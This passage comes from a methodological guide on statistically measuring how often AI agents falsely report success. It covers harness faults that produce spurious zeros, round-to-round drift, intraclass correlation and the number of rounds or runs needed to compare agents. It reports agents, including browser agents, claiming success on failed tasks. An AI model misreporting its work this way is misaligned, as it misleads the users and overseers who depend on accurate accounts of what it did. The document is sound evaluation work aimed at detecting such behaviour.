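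A second zero comes from an experiment on the page layout. The harness gives the agent a numbered list of the links and fields on the page, and "Logout" normally comes first. The author added three decoy links at the top, moving "Logout" to fourth place, and saw no false successes in 26 runs. The upper bound on the false-success rate is 10.9%, well below the original 38%, so the layout almost certainly made a difference. The author thinks the agent still took an unnecessary extra step but clicked something harmless, so the result doesn't show that it had learned when to stop.

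Across the 160 runs in the table, the two models falsely reported success 91 times and never reported that they had failed. If those 91 runs are treated as independent, the upper bound on the share of failures reported honestly is 3.2% for this mix of tasks and models. But when the author cleared the browser's cookies halfway through the login task and forced the page to reload, Mistral Small reported the failure honestly in 18 of 20 runs. The login page had reappeared, which gave the agent an obvious fault to report. The 3.2% bound therefore applies only to the original conditions.

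### Zeros from a faulty harness

The harness leaked a description of each of three changes to the login task into the agent's prompt for that condition. The description warned the agent at the step where it would otherwise have gone wrong, and all three conditions showed zero false successes. For a few hours, the author thought the changes themselves had eliminated them.

An upper bound does not protect against this kind of mistake. Every run contained the same warning, so 300 runs instead of a handful would have produced a narrow interval that was still wrong. An earlier attempt at the same experiment had also failed, because the change took effect on the wrong page. After fixing the leak, the author found that the agent could not notice two of the three changes. The agent reads only visible text and positions, but one change renamed hidden labels in the page's code and the other covered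 the page with a pop-up.

Another of the author's scripts was meant to test whether false successes follow a fixed pattern of steps. It could only report 100%, because it looked for the pattern only in runs already labelled as false successes. The author rewrote it to label every run, and the pattern then held in 17 of 17 false successes. This is much better evidence, although the exact one-sided lower bound on the rate is still only 84%.

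Anthropic similarly advises that when a capable model's success rate on a task is zero over many attempts, the task is more often broken than the model incapable. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* adds that errors in the test environment sometimes let agents cheat the evaluation. A false-success rate of zero warrants the same suspicion, particularly because most people hope for that result.

Two checks would catch many of these faults. The first is to read the full text the model received in a few runs, including anything the harness inserted. The second is to run the scoring program on a saved run known to be a false success, such as one that ends on the logout page with a claim of success. If the program doesn't count that run as a false success, a round with none recorded isn't evidence that none occurred.

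Detailed logs also help. The author found five measurement errors in the harness, two of them only because the harness happened to record which element the agent clicked and how many steps it took.

### When the model is withdrawn

Partway through the study, Groq stopped offering Llama-3.3-70B to the author. Groq announced the change on June 17, 2026, and ended access for free and developer accounts on August 16, but customers with a committed-spend enterprise contract are unaffected. The author's claim that nobody can now add to the 89 runs is therefore slightly too strong. DigitalOcean (2026), another host, deprecated the same model on August 18.

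The model's weights are public, so anyone with suitable hardware could still run it. But a new deployment would use different software and perhaps different numerical precision, so its results should form a separate series. It would be reassuring if the two series agreed, but if they didn't, the difference would be hard to explain.

Groq recommends gpt-oss-120b as one replacement, and that model had no false successes in 20 runs of the login task. A team that switched to it might see its false-success rate drop from 38% to zero and credit the drop to an improvement in its own harness. The author had planned to add a step that verifies each action and compare results before and after, but lost access to the model before starting. Running the versions with and without that step side by side from the start would have avoided this problem.

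### Running and comparing several rounds

An evaluator comparing agents can first guard against drift by interleaving them, so that each round includes every agent in random order. Suppose two agents both have a false-success rate of 10% when the provider's servers are quiet and 16% when they are busy. Testing one on a quiet day and the other on a busy day would show a 6-point difference, even though the agents perform equally well under the same conditions. If they are interleaved, and half the rounds fall on busy days, both average about 13%.

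Differences between machines need the same treatment. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had every machine run every combination of harness and model, so a slow machine would affect all of them. But they ran the larger model a day after the smaller one, so drift could have affected that comparison. To check, they looked at an earlier experiment in which runs of the two models had overlapped in time. It showed a gain of 0.0075, similar to the 0.0091 in the main comparison, which makes drift an unlikely explanation.

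Once the rounds are complete, the evaluator should plot their rates in time order, because the chi-square test doesn't take order into account. If the author's eight sessions had run from the lowest rate to the highest, the chi-square statistic would still be 7.6 and its p-value 0.37. But the *Cochran-Armitage test*, which tests for a steady rise or fall, would give a p-value of about 0.01. In the order the author lists the sessions, that test gives about 0.22.

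The simple chi-square test suits repeated runs of a single task, but on a suite of different tasks it can miss drift because it overestimates how much results vary by chance. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) ran ten models five times each on 28 tasks involving particle-physics software. The standard deviation of a model's number of passes across rounds averaged only 0.94 tasks. If every task had the same 70% chance of passing, it would be 2.4. Most tasks presumably gave the same result nearly every time, so even a modest shift in the total could be a real change.

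*Cochran's Q test* handles this by comparing each task with itself. Let R be the number of rounds, Tᵣ the number of false successes in round r, T̄ the average of those totals, and Lᵢ the number of rounds in which task i was a false success. Then

$$Q = \frac{R(R-1)\sum_r (T_r-\bar{T})^2}{\sum_i L_i(R-L_i)}$$

An evaluator compares Q with a chi-square distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. Tasks that are false successes in every round or in none add nothing to the sum in Q's denominator, so they don't inflate the expected variation.

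In a constructed example, 50 tasks produce 25, 21, 29, 23 and 27 false successes in five rounds. The simple test gives 3.2 on 4 degrees of freedom (p = 0.53), which is consistent with chance. But if 20 of the tasks are false successes every time, 20 never are, and the other ten are false successes in two or three of the five rounds, Cochran's Q is 13.3 (p = 0.01). Only those ten tasks vary, and their results change together from round to round more than they usually would if the runs were independent.

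If the rounds differ by more than chance, one remedy is to widen the interval. For a single task, dividing the chi-square statistic by its degrees of freedom gives a *dispersion factor*, and multiplying the standard error by the square root of this factor allows for the extra variation. The login data have a factor of 1.08, which widens the interval by only 4%. A factor of 2 would widen it by 41%. With only eight rounds, the factor is very uncertain. Even if the rate were constant, the factor would usually fall between 0.24 and 2.29. Evaluators normally don't narrow the interval when the factor is below 1.

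Small sessions may hide real drift, so it can be safer to treat each session as one measurement. The eight session rates average 38.1%, with a standard error of 16.0/√8, or 5.7 points. For eight measurements, the t distribution gives a 95% interval that extends 2.36 standard errors to each side, or about 25% to 51%. This is somewhat wider than the pooled interval of 29% to 49%, but it allows the true rate to vary between sessions. It still assumes that the sessions cover the conditions of interest.

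A large disagreement between rounds is also a reason to look for a cause, because a wider interval doesn't fix a broken setup. The tasks whose results changed are the best place to start. In the five repeated rounds in *AgentLens*, 60.5% of the variance in the overall score came from whether the agent reached a verified final state. Comparing a passing and a failing run of the same task, including their versions, errors and response times, may show whether the agent made a different choice or the environment behaved differently. The unusual round stays in the total unless the logs show a fault that the agent could not have caused, in which case the exclusion rule written before the first round applies.

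## Calculating the number of rounds for a stated precision

If rounds differ only by chance, an evaluator can calculate how many are needed for a given precision. This section uses the example of an agent with a false-success rate of about 10% on a suite of 50 tasks. The evaluator wants a 95% interval with a margin of about 2 percentage points on either side of the estimate. This takes nine rounds if the claim covers only those 50 tasks, but no number of rounds is enough if the claim also covers similar tasks.

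### The two parts of the variance

The outcome of one run of a randomly chosen task has variance p(1 − p), where p is the average rate. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of that variance due to differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. It is 0 if every task has the same rate and 1 if each task gives the same result on every run.

In the running example, ρ is 0.5. This would happen if, for instance, nine of the 50 tasks produced a false success 55% of the time and the other 41 never did.

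Averaging over N tasks and m rounds gives an estimate with variance

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\rho\,p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}{Nm}$$

The first term is the task part and the second is the attempt part. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding rounds shrinks only the second. Miller uses the same split for questions and answers, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives it for agents. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise.

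Lowering the model's temperature doesn't get around this. Miller gives the example of a true/false test where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions, which makes ρ one third. At temperature 0, each answer becomes fixed, so the attempt part disappears, but the task part triples. The total for a single round is unchanged, but repetition can't reduce any of it.

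### From a margin to a number of rounds

For a claim about these tasks alone, the task part drops out, since the evaluator has run every task in question. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to the margin d and solving for m gives

$$m = \frac{1.96^2\,(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}{N d^2}$$

In the example, the number of rounds is 3.84 × 0.5 × 0.09 / (50 × 0.0004), or 8.6, which rounds up to 9. A margin of 1 point would take 35 rounds, and a margin of 5 points would take 2.

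For a claim about similar tasks, both parts count. The margin then falls quickly at first and stops just below 6 points.

| Rounds of 50 tasks | Margin for these tasks | Margin for tasks like these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 8.3 points |
| 3 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 5.9 |

Treating the 450 runs in nine rounds as 450 independent observations with one shared rate, a common shortcut, gives a margin of 2.8 points, which is too wide for a claim about these tasks and much too narrow for a claim about similar ones. Miller warns against pooling runs in this way when the claim covers new questions. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the pooled formula, although the intervals in its results are wide enough to allow for differences between questions.

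Wang thinks the narrower claim is seldom right. He accepts it for a driving test with published questions or a set of important open problems. A team's fixed release tests also seem to be a legitimate case. Wang criticises the benchmark Terminal-Bench for publishing intervals that contain only the attempt part. Anyone who reads a benchmark score as a measure of general reliability needs the right-hand column.

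### Estimating ρ from pilot rounds

The evaluator doesn't know ρ in advance, but two or more pilot rounds give an estimate. For a task with c false successes in m rounds, the attempt variance is c(m − c) / (m(m − 1)). Averaging this over all tasks gives W. Next, let B be the ordinary sample variance of the tasks' observed rates. B is too large to serve as the task variance, because observed rates also scatter by chance, so the evaluator subtracts that scatter:

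$$\hat\rho = \frac{B - W/m}{B - W/m + W}$$

Suppose a pilot of four rounds on the 50 tasks produces 20 false successes in 200 runs, distributed as follows.

| False successes in four rounds (constructed) | Tasks | Attempt variance per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |

W is 0.0433 and B is 0.0587. Subtracting 0.0433/4 from B leaves a task variance of 0.0478, so ρ is about 0.52.

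The subtraction matters most when there are few rounds. Mustahsan and colleagues measured ρ for agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, but left the subtraction out of their formula. For GPT-4o with web search on the easiest questions, their value fell from 0.648 with two attempts per question to 0.561 with 64. They conclude that ρ stabilizes after 8 to 16 attempts on easier questions and needs at least 32 on hard ones. Applying the subtraction to their figures gives 0.573 with two attempts and 0.558 with 64, so most of the slow convergence came from leaving it out.

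Two attempts are still risky when the outcome is rare. On GAIA's 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o was right only 6.6% of the time, and the corrected value is 0.20 with two attempts but 0.30 with 64. False successes are often as rare as those correct answers, or rarer, so the same risk applies when measuring them.

An evaluator who cares only about the tasks in the suite does not need to estimate ρ. W is an estimate of (1 − ρ)p(1 − p), so the formula becomes m = 3.84W/(Nd²). W is half the share of tasks with mixed results after two pilot rounds, or a third of the share after three. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, 28.0% of the combinations of model and task had both successes and failures in the first three valid attempts, which gives a W of 0.093. If an agent's false successes varied that much on 50 tasks, a 2-point margin would take 18 rounds.

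A pilot gives only a rough plan. In the constructed example, the standard error of ρ is about 0.15, so values from 0.2 to 0.8 are plausible. Because W is uncertain, the required number of rounds could be anywhere from 3 to 14.

The evaluator also should not save money by dropping the 40 tasks that had no false successes, because a task with a 10% false-success rate has a 66% chance of showing none in four attempts.

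### Published values of ρ

When a benchmark publishes the standard deviation between rounds but no results for individual tasks, a reader can still roughly estimate ρ. If every task had the same rate, the standard deviation would be √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing the published standard deviation by this value and squaring the result gives an estimate of 1 − ρ.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten rounds of 500 tasks with each agent. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness passed 34.4% of runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds. The formula for equal rates gives 2.1 points, so ρ is about 0.5. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the standard deviation was 1.1 points and the formula gives 2.2, so ρ is about 0.7. Across all twelve configurations, ρ ranges from 0.07 to 0.82.

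Much of that spread is probably noise. With only ten rounds, the 1.5-point figure is consistent with any ρ from 0 to about 0.76. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five answers each and a 50% success rate, estimates of the attempt variance from the five round totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates from individual questions. At a 10% success rate, the ratio would be closer to 33, which is still a strong reason to publish results for each task.

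Bjarnason and colleagues' pass@5 and pass^5 figures do depend on results for individual tasks. Fitting a beta distribution to these figures gives a ρ of about 0.6 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.7 for Devstral-2. The Devstral-2 value matches the estimate from that model's round totals, and the DeepSWE-preview value is a little higher than the corresponding estimate.

Other measurements mostly fall between 0.5 and 0.8:

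- Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their agents 64 times per question. They found values between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA and between 0.50 and 0.74 on FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require several documents.
- In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent passed 68% of its runs on 150 tasks. It passed 77 of the tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none. Whatever happened on the other 45 tasks, ρ must lie between about 0.6 and 0.8.
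- Wang found that a particular beta distribution describes how success rates vary across questions on many benchmarks. It implies a ρ of exactly 0.5 at every success rate. He also found that better models tend to split more sharply into questions they nearly always get right and questions they nearly always get wrong, which would make their ρ higher.

All of these values are for correct answers or passed tasks. A search found no published ρ for false successes. The nearest substitute comes from the browser-agent study in the previous section, which gave false-success counts for two models on four tasks with 20 runs each. Those counts give a ρ of 0.70 for Mistral Small and 0.89 for gpt-oss-120b. Four tasks are far too few for a general estimate, particularly as one task produced no false successes and almost every run on two others was a false success.

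For some agents, the pass-rate figure is a reasonable substitute. Jarmak describes a model that submitted work in all its runs but solved only 44%. If submitting counts as a claim of success, each failure is a false success, so the pass rate and the false-success rate have the same ρ. The agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, came close to this, since 93% of its unsolved runs ended with it submitting code that failed the tests.

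If an agent sometimes admits failure, ρ can be much lower for its false successes than for its pass rate. Suppose it fails 20% of runs and claims success in half of those failures, at random, so its false-success rate is 10%. If the pass rate has a ρ of 0.7, false successes have a ρ of only 0.31, because the random choice of what to report adds variation within each task. An evaluator who used 0.7 for false successes would plan 6 rounds for the running example, which needs 12.

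| ρ | Rounds for a 2-point margin on these 50 tasks | Smallest possible margin for tasks like these |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 13 | 4.6 points |
| 0.5 | 9 | 5.9 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 7.9 |

The cautious value of ρ depends on whether the claim is about these tasks or about similar ones. For a claim about these tasks, the cautious value is 0, which doubles the planned number of rounds from 9 to 18. For a claim about similar tasks, it is 1, which gives a margin of 8.3 points however many rounds the evaluator runs.

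### Rounds for other rates and suites

The next table keeps ρ at 0.5 and the margin at 2 points. The last three columns give the margin that would remain for similar tasks after unlimited rounds.

| False-success rate | Rounds, 20 tasks | Rounds, 50 tasks | Rounds, 200 tasks | Limit, 20 tasks | Limit, 50 tasks | Limit, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4.3 points | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
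| 5% | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 22 | 9 | 3 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 51 | 21 | 6 | 14.2 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The number of rounds needed depends on the size of the suite. Along each row, the total number of runs stays roughly the same until the suite is so large that rounding up to a whole round adds many runs. At a rate of 10%, a 2-point margin on the suite's own tasks takes about 430 runs, or 22 rounds of 20 tasks (440 runs) or 9 rounds of 50 (450 runs). A suite of 200 tasks takes 3 rounds (600 runs) because 2 rounds (400 runs) fall just short.

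The top rows are too optimistic because the formula assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this assumption for pass rates and found a significant departure in only one of twelve configurations, though ten rounds can reveal only large departures. The assumption is less safe for low false-success rates. At a rate of 2%, two rounds of 50 tasks produce about two false successes, and the interval around such a small count extends much further above it than below.

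A simple fix is to calculate p(1 − p) at the upper end of the desired interval instead of at the expected rate. This follows the logic of the Wilson interval and keeps the upper limit within the margin. The 2% row becomes 10, 4 and 1 rounds, and the 5% row becomes 16, 7 and 2. The running example needs 11 rounds instead of 9, although the 9-round interval, from 8.2% to 12.1%, misses its target only slightly.

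Whether a margin of 2 points is precise enough also depends on the false-success rate. It is quite precise around a rate of 30%, but around 2% it is too wide to distinguish an agent that almost never falsely reports success from one that does so in 4% of runs. A margin of 1 point at a rate of 2% would take about 8 rounds of 50 tasks, before the adjustment for small counts.

### Tasks or rounds under a fixed budget

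If the evaluator can do at most 450 runs and already has a large pool of tasks, the best way to support a claim about similar tasks is to run as many different tasks as possible.

| Plan | Runs | Margin for tasks like these |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 9 rounds | 450 | 6.2 points |
| 150 tasks, 3 rounds | 450 | 3.9 |
| 450 tasks, 1 round | 450 | 2.8 |

The attempt part is the same in all three plans because it depends on the total number of runs. The task part falls as tasks are added. Mustahsan and colleagues derive this rule. In their example of 400 runs, 100 tasks with four attempts each have a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. They assume a ρ of about 0.83, higher than any they measured, but with a ρ of 0.5 the reduction is still 65%.

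Reaching a 2-point margin for similar tasks would take 865 tasks run once each, or 577 run three times each. Even with unlimited rounds, the suite would need at least 433 tasks.

An evaluator who runs each task only once can't estimate the attempt variance, and so can't calculate a separate margin for the tasks in the suite or tell an intermittent false success from a constant one. Repeating a random subset of the tasks would allow the evaluator to estimate that variance with fewer runs than repeating them all.

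New tasks also cost money. Someone has to write each one, build its environment and test its check, and that can cost far more than a run. If a new task costs as much as k runs, the number of rounds that gives the smallest variance for the money is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\,k}$$

With a ρ of 0.5, the best number of rounds is the square root of k, which is three if a new task costs as much as 9 runs, five if it costs as much as 25, and ten if it costs as much as 100. If a new task costs as much as 25 runs, reaching the 2-point margin with five rounds would take 519 new tasks and cost as much as about 15,600 runs. Reaching it with one round would take 865 new tasks and cost as much as about 22,500 runs. There is no such saving if the tasks already exist.

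Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for 60,000 runs, or about 426,000 per run. At that rate, nine rounds of 50 tasks would use about 190 million tokens, and 865 single runs would use about 370 million. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, those plans would cost roughly $190 and $370. Prices differ widely between models, and longer tasks use more tokens, so a few pilot runs are a better basis for a budget.

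The formulas treat each task as an independent draw from the population, so they overstate precision when tasks come in groups, such as several issues from one software project. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage made the standard error 3.05 times larger, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. Similarly, 50 tasks from five projects may give a much less precise estimate of the false-success rate on new projects than 50 tasks from 50 projects.

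### The rounds a failures-only rate takes

Each round yields fewer observations if the false-success rate is calculated over failed runs rather than all runs. Suppose the agent fails 10 of the 50 tasks in each round and falsely reports success in 10% of its failures. A margin of error of 5 percentage points would take 139 failures, or 14 rounds, if the failures are independent. If the rate were instead 10% of all runs, the same margin would take only 3 rounds, again assuming independence. The number of rounds increases as the rate approaches 50%. In the airline tasks that Advani studied, 22% of runs failed and 45% of those failures were false successes. A suite of 50 such tasks would need about 35 rounds for a 5-point margin.

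The 14-round and 3-round figures are not directly comparable because their 10% rates describe different agents. One false success per 10 failures is 2% of all runs, and a 5-point margin among failures corresponds to a 1-point margin among all runs. Estimating a rate of 2% of all runs to within 1 point takes 16 rounds, close to the 14 needed for the failures-only rate. Both rates count the same few false successes, so the failures-only rate wastes no information.

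The main disadvantage of measuring the false-success rate over failed tasks is that it requires more rounds as the agent improves. If the agent fails 5 tasks per round instead of 10, the 5-point margin takes 28 rounds, and with 2 failures per round it takes 70. When the rate is measured over all runs, an improving agent needs fewer rounds. Halving the failures lowers this rate from 2% to 1%, and a 1-point margin then takes about 8 rounds instead of 16.

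Failures are also unlikely to be independent, because the same hard tasks tend to fail in every round. Fourteen rounds may therefore yield 140 failures from little more than ten tasks. The baseline agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare* failed the same 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. If the failures come from the same ten tasks and the ρ among them is 0.5, the margin for similar hard tasks can't drop below about 13 points.

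### Three rounds or five

Published evaluations often use three rounds. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on instructions with missing details, reports whether each agent succeeded in at least one of three runs and whether it succeeded in all three. Mustahsan and colleagues criticise averaging three runs without reporting an interval, and say that five or more attempts per task make estimates substantially more stable.

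For a 2-point margin on the suite's own tasks, three rounds are enough in 4 of the table's 12 combinations of rate and suite size, and five are enough in 6. After the adjustment for small counts, three rounds are enough in 3 combinations and five in 4. All but one of the remaining cases involve suites of 200 tasks. On 50 tasks with a 10% rate, three rounds give a margin of 3.4 points and five give 2.6. On 20 tasks with a 30% rate, the margins are 8.2 and 6.4 points. Five rounds of 100 tasks, the design that Vrdoljak and colleagues used, would give a margin of 1.9 points at a 10% rate.

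The advice works better for claims about similar tasks, though for a different reason. When ρ is 0.5, three rounds remove a third of the variance of a single round and five remove 40%, while unlimited rounds would remove only half. Running more than three or five rounds therefore adds little precision, even if the margin is still too wide to be useful.

Later rounds bring only small gains in precision, as a much larger design shows. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks, and gives each agent 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, or more than 10,000 runs. For an agent with a 10% false-success rate and a ρ of 0.5, going from five rounds to twenty would reduce the margin from 0.8 points to 0.4 for those tasks, and from 2.0 points to 1.9 for similar tasks. The extra attempts are more useful for measuring consistency, such as how often an agent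 succeeds ten times in a row on the same task.

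## How many rounds a comparison between agents takes

Teams often measure false-success rates to find out whether a change to an agent lowered its rate, or which of two agents has the lower rate. These comparisons take more runs than estimating a single rate. The difference between two rates is often smaller than the rates themselves, and its estimate is less certain than either rate's because it includes the random error in both.

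### Power and the two-sample formula

A test comparing two agents may show a difference even when they have the same underlying rate. Evaluators usually limit the chance of this to 5%, and this limit is called the *significance level*. The test may also miss a real difference. *Statistical power* is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, and the usual target is 80%.

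For two agents with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent runs each agent needs is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The first z is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, and the second is 0.84 for 80% power. If the agents' rates are 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 432 runs for each agent and 864 in total. Estimating a single rate of 10% to within 5 points takes 138 runs.

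Much of the increase comes from the 0.84. Without it, the formula gives 212 runs per agent, and a true gap of 5 points just reaches the test's threshold of 1.96 standard errors. The measured gap falls below the true gap about half the time, so the test would miss the difference in about half of all experiments. The extra runs raise the chance of detecting it from 50% to 80%.

Even with 432 runs each, a measured gap of 5 points has a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 8.5. The comparison shows which agent is better but gives only a rough idea of how much better.

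| Rate of one agent | Rate of the other | Independent runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 197 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 903 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,316 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,211 |

Showing that one agent has half the false-success rate of another takes more rounds when both rates are low. In the browser-agent study, 20 runs per model on one task were enough to distinguish two models only because their rates on that task were 60% and 10%.

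These figures are for one pair of agents. Six agents form 15 pairs, and a simple way to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% is to test each pair at a fifteenth of that level. This raises the number of runs needed from 432 to about 785.

### Running both agents on the same tasks

The 432 runs would each use a different, randomly chosen task. If both agents repeat the same 50 tasks, and the claim covers only those tasks, the calculation can leave out the differences between tasks. If ρ, the share of the variation that comes from those differences, is 0.5 for both agents, each agent needs about 216 runs, half as many. At 50 runs per round, that is 4.3 rounds, so each agent needs 5.

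Running the same calculation in reverse gives the smallest improvement that a planned number of rounds is likely to detect. The next table assumes that the old agent has a false-success rate of 10%.

| Rounds of 50 tasks, each agent | Highest new rate that the test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 4.2% |
| 5 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 6.5% |
| 20 | 7.5% |

With three rounds, a change that lowered the rate from 10% to 6% would probably go undetected. An evaluator who finds no difference should report that the test could not detect a change of that size, since the result doesn't show that the rate stayed the same.

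A claim about similar tasks needs more rounds. Giving both agents the same tasks still helps, because a suite that happens to be hard is hard for both. Miller shows that how much it helps depends on the correlation between the agents' rates across tasks. Most of the luck in choosing tasks cancels out of the difference if both agents tend to fail on the same tasks, but little of it does if each has its own weak spots.

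| Correlation between the agents' task rates | Rounds of the same 50 tasks | Different tasks needed, one run each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 227 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 247 |
| 0.5 | no number is enough | 330 |
| 0 | no number is enough | 432 |

This table again uses rates of 5% and 10% and a ρ of 0.5. Below a correlation of about 0.81, 50 tasks are too few no matter how many times the agents repeat them. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an analysis by Srinivasan in which 7% to 23% of the variation in outcomes came from particular agents doing better or worse on particular tasks. If ρ is 0.5, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. These figures describe agents' outcomes in general, so the correlation for false successes may differ.

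*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) gives an example of how additional reruns can add little precision. It compared harnesses before and after two revisions in 27 independent series of revisions. At 80% power, the design could detect an average change of about 6.5 points in the benchmark score. By the paper's estimate, rerunning the same harnesses without limit would lower that only to 5.9 points, because the results of the revisions varied from one series to the next. Expanding the study to 126 series would allow it to detect a change of about 3 points, but would cost about $85,000.

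### Comparing task by task

To benefit from shared tasks, the evaluator has to analyse the results in pairs. For each task, they average each agent's outcomes over all rounds and subtract one average from the other. If dᵢ is the difference on task i, d̄ is the average of the N differences and s is their standard deviation, the standard error for a claim about similar tasks is

$$SE(\bar d) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

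Suppose agents A and B each do five rounds of 50 tasks, with these results.

| False successes by A in five rounds (constructed) | By B | Tasks | Difference in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 40 points |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 40 points |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −20 points |

Agent A has 25 false successes in 250 runs (10%) and agent B has 12 (4.8%), a gap of 5.2 points. Treating the two sets of tasks as unrelated samples gives a 95% interval of about −3 to 13 points, which includes zero. Pairing the results by task gives differences with a standard deviation of 14.5 points, so the standard error is 2.0 points and the interval is about 1.2 to 9.2. For a claim about these 50 tasks alone, only the variation between attempts counts, and the interval narrows to about 2.1 to 8.3.

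It is important to average each task's rounds before pairing. *AgentRewind* (2026), which compares ways for agents to recover from errors on 82 tasks, warns that pairing individual runs treats repeats of one task as independent evidence and makes the test too likely to find a difference. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), each comparison had 13 repeats per task, which contained only as much information about tasks in general as one to five independent pairs, depending on the model and the outcome.

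Jarmak followed this procedure when she reran her five tasks, so the 15 runs per configuration gave only five paired differences. Their average was 2.41 standard errors from zero, below the 2.78 needed for statistical significance with so few differences.

Pairing also requires both agents to start from exactly the same state. Jarmak describes an experiment she planned in which one configuration would have received a modified copy of the code and the other the original. The tasks had the same names, but she rejected the pairing because the agents would not have faced the same work. Different time limits or tool permissions would also invalidate the pairing, unless they are part of the change under test.

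### McNemar's test on a single round

When each agent has done only one round, evaluators often use *McNemar's test*, which ignores every task on which the two agents had the same outcome. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that such tasks carry no information about which agent is better. If the agents are equally good, each remaining task is like a coin toss. Six tasks that all favour the same agent give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. Five give 0.063, so the test can't reach the 5% level unless the agents' outcomes differ on at least six tasks.

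This makes the test weak on small suites. On 50 tasks, false-success rates of 10% and 5% differ by only 2.5 tasks. Even if the better agent never falsely reported success on a task that the other handled correctly, the test would detect the difference in about 4% of experiments. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) makes the same calculation for a 5-point improvement on 60 tasks and finds 7.9% power. Reaching 80% power would take 157 tasks.

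A significant result from one round can also disappear in the next. The test uses one outcome per task for each agent, so it can't distinguish a stable difference from one that would vanish if the same agents ran again. Liu and Han measured this by running seven models in three harnesses on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and repeating many of the rounds unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical repeat changed 13% of outcomes, the same share as replacing the harness.

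They then looked for tasks that one harness reliably won. In 12 cases, two harnesses got different results on a task in both rounds. The same harness won both times in 5 of these cases, and the winner changed in the other 7, about what coin tosses would give.

The larger set of 445 tasks produced a more misleading result. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first round. In the second, one trailed another by 3.4 points, with a p-value of 0.024 after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both rounds, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Anyone who had run only the second round would have reported a significant difference between harnesses.

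The risk is greater when something affects a whole round at once. Jarmak cites a 2018 study by Reimers and Gurevych, who compared single scores from machine-learning models that differed only in the random starting point of their training. They found "significant" differences in up to 26% of comparisons, although the test should have limited this to 5%. One lucky start could improve many of a model's answers together. A change in a provider's software could affect an agent's round in a similar way, and only further rounds spread over time would expose it.

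Near the 5% threshold, the choice of formula can also change whether a difference is significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined seven pairs of leaderboard models whose scores were within 2 points of each other. For six of the pairs, none of four tests showed a significant difference. For the seventh, the approximate version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054. A difference whose significance depends on the formula is too weak to support a ranking.

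### Gains of one or two points in pass rate

Bjarnason and colleagues used their ten rounds per configuration to calculate how many rounds a comparison of pass rates needs. If σ is the standard deviation between rounds and Δ is the difference to detect, each agent needs

$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

This is the two-sample formula, but each observation is a whole round of 500 tasks instead of a single run. The table below assumes 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level. Its three values of σ are the lowest, median and highest from the experiments.

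| Gain in pass@1 | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 rounds | 36 rounds | 51 rounds |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 rounds, or 4,500 runs per agent. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 rounds, or 18,000 runs per agent. Raising the power from 80% to 95% increases the number of rounds for a 2-point gain from 9 to 15.

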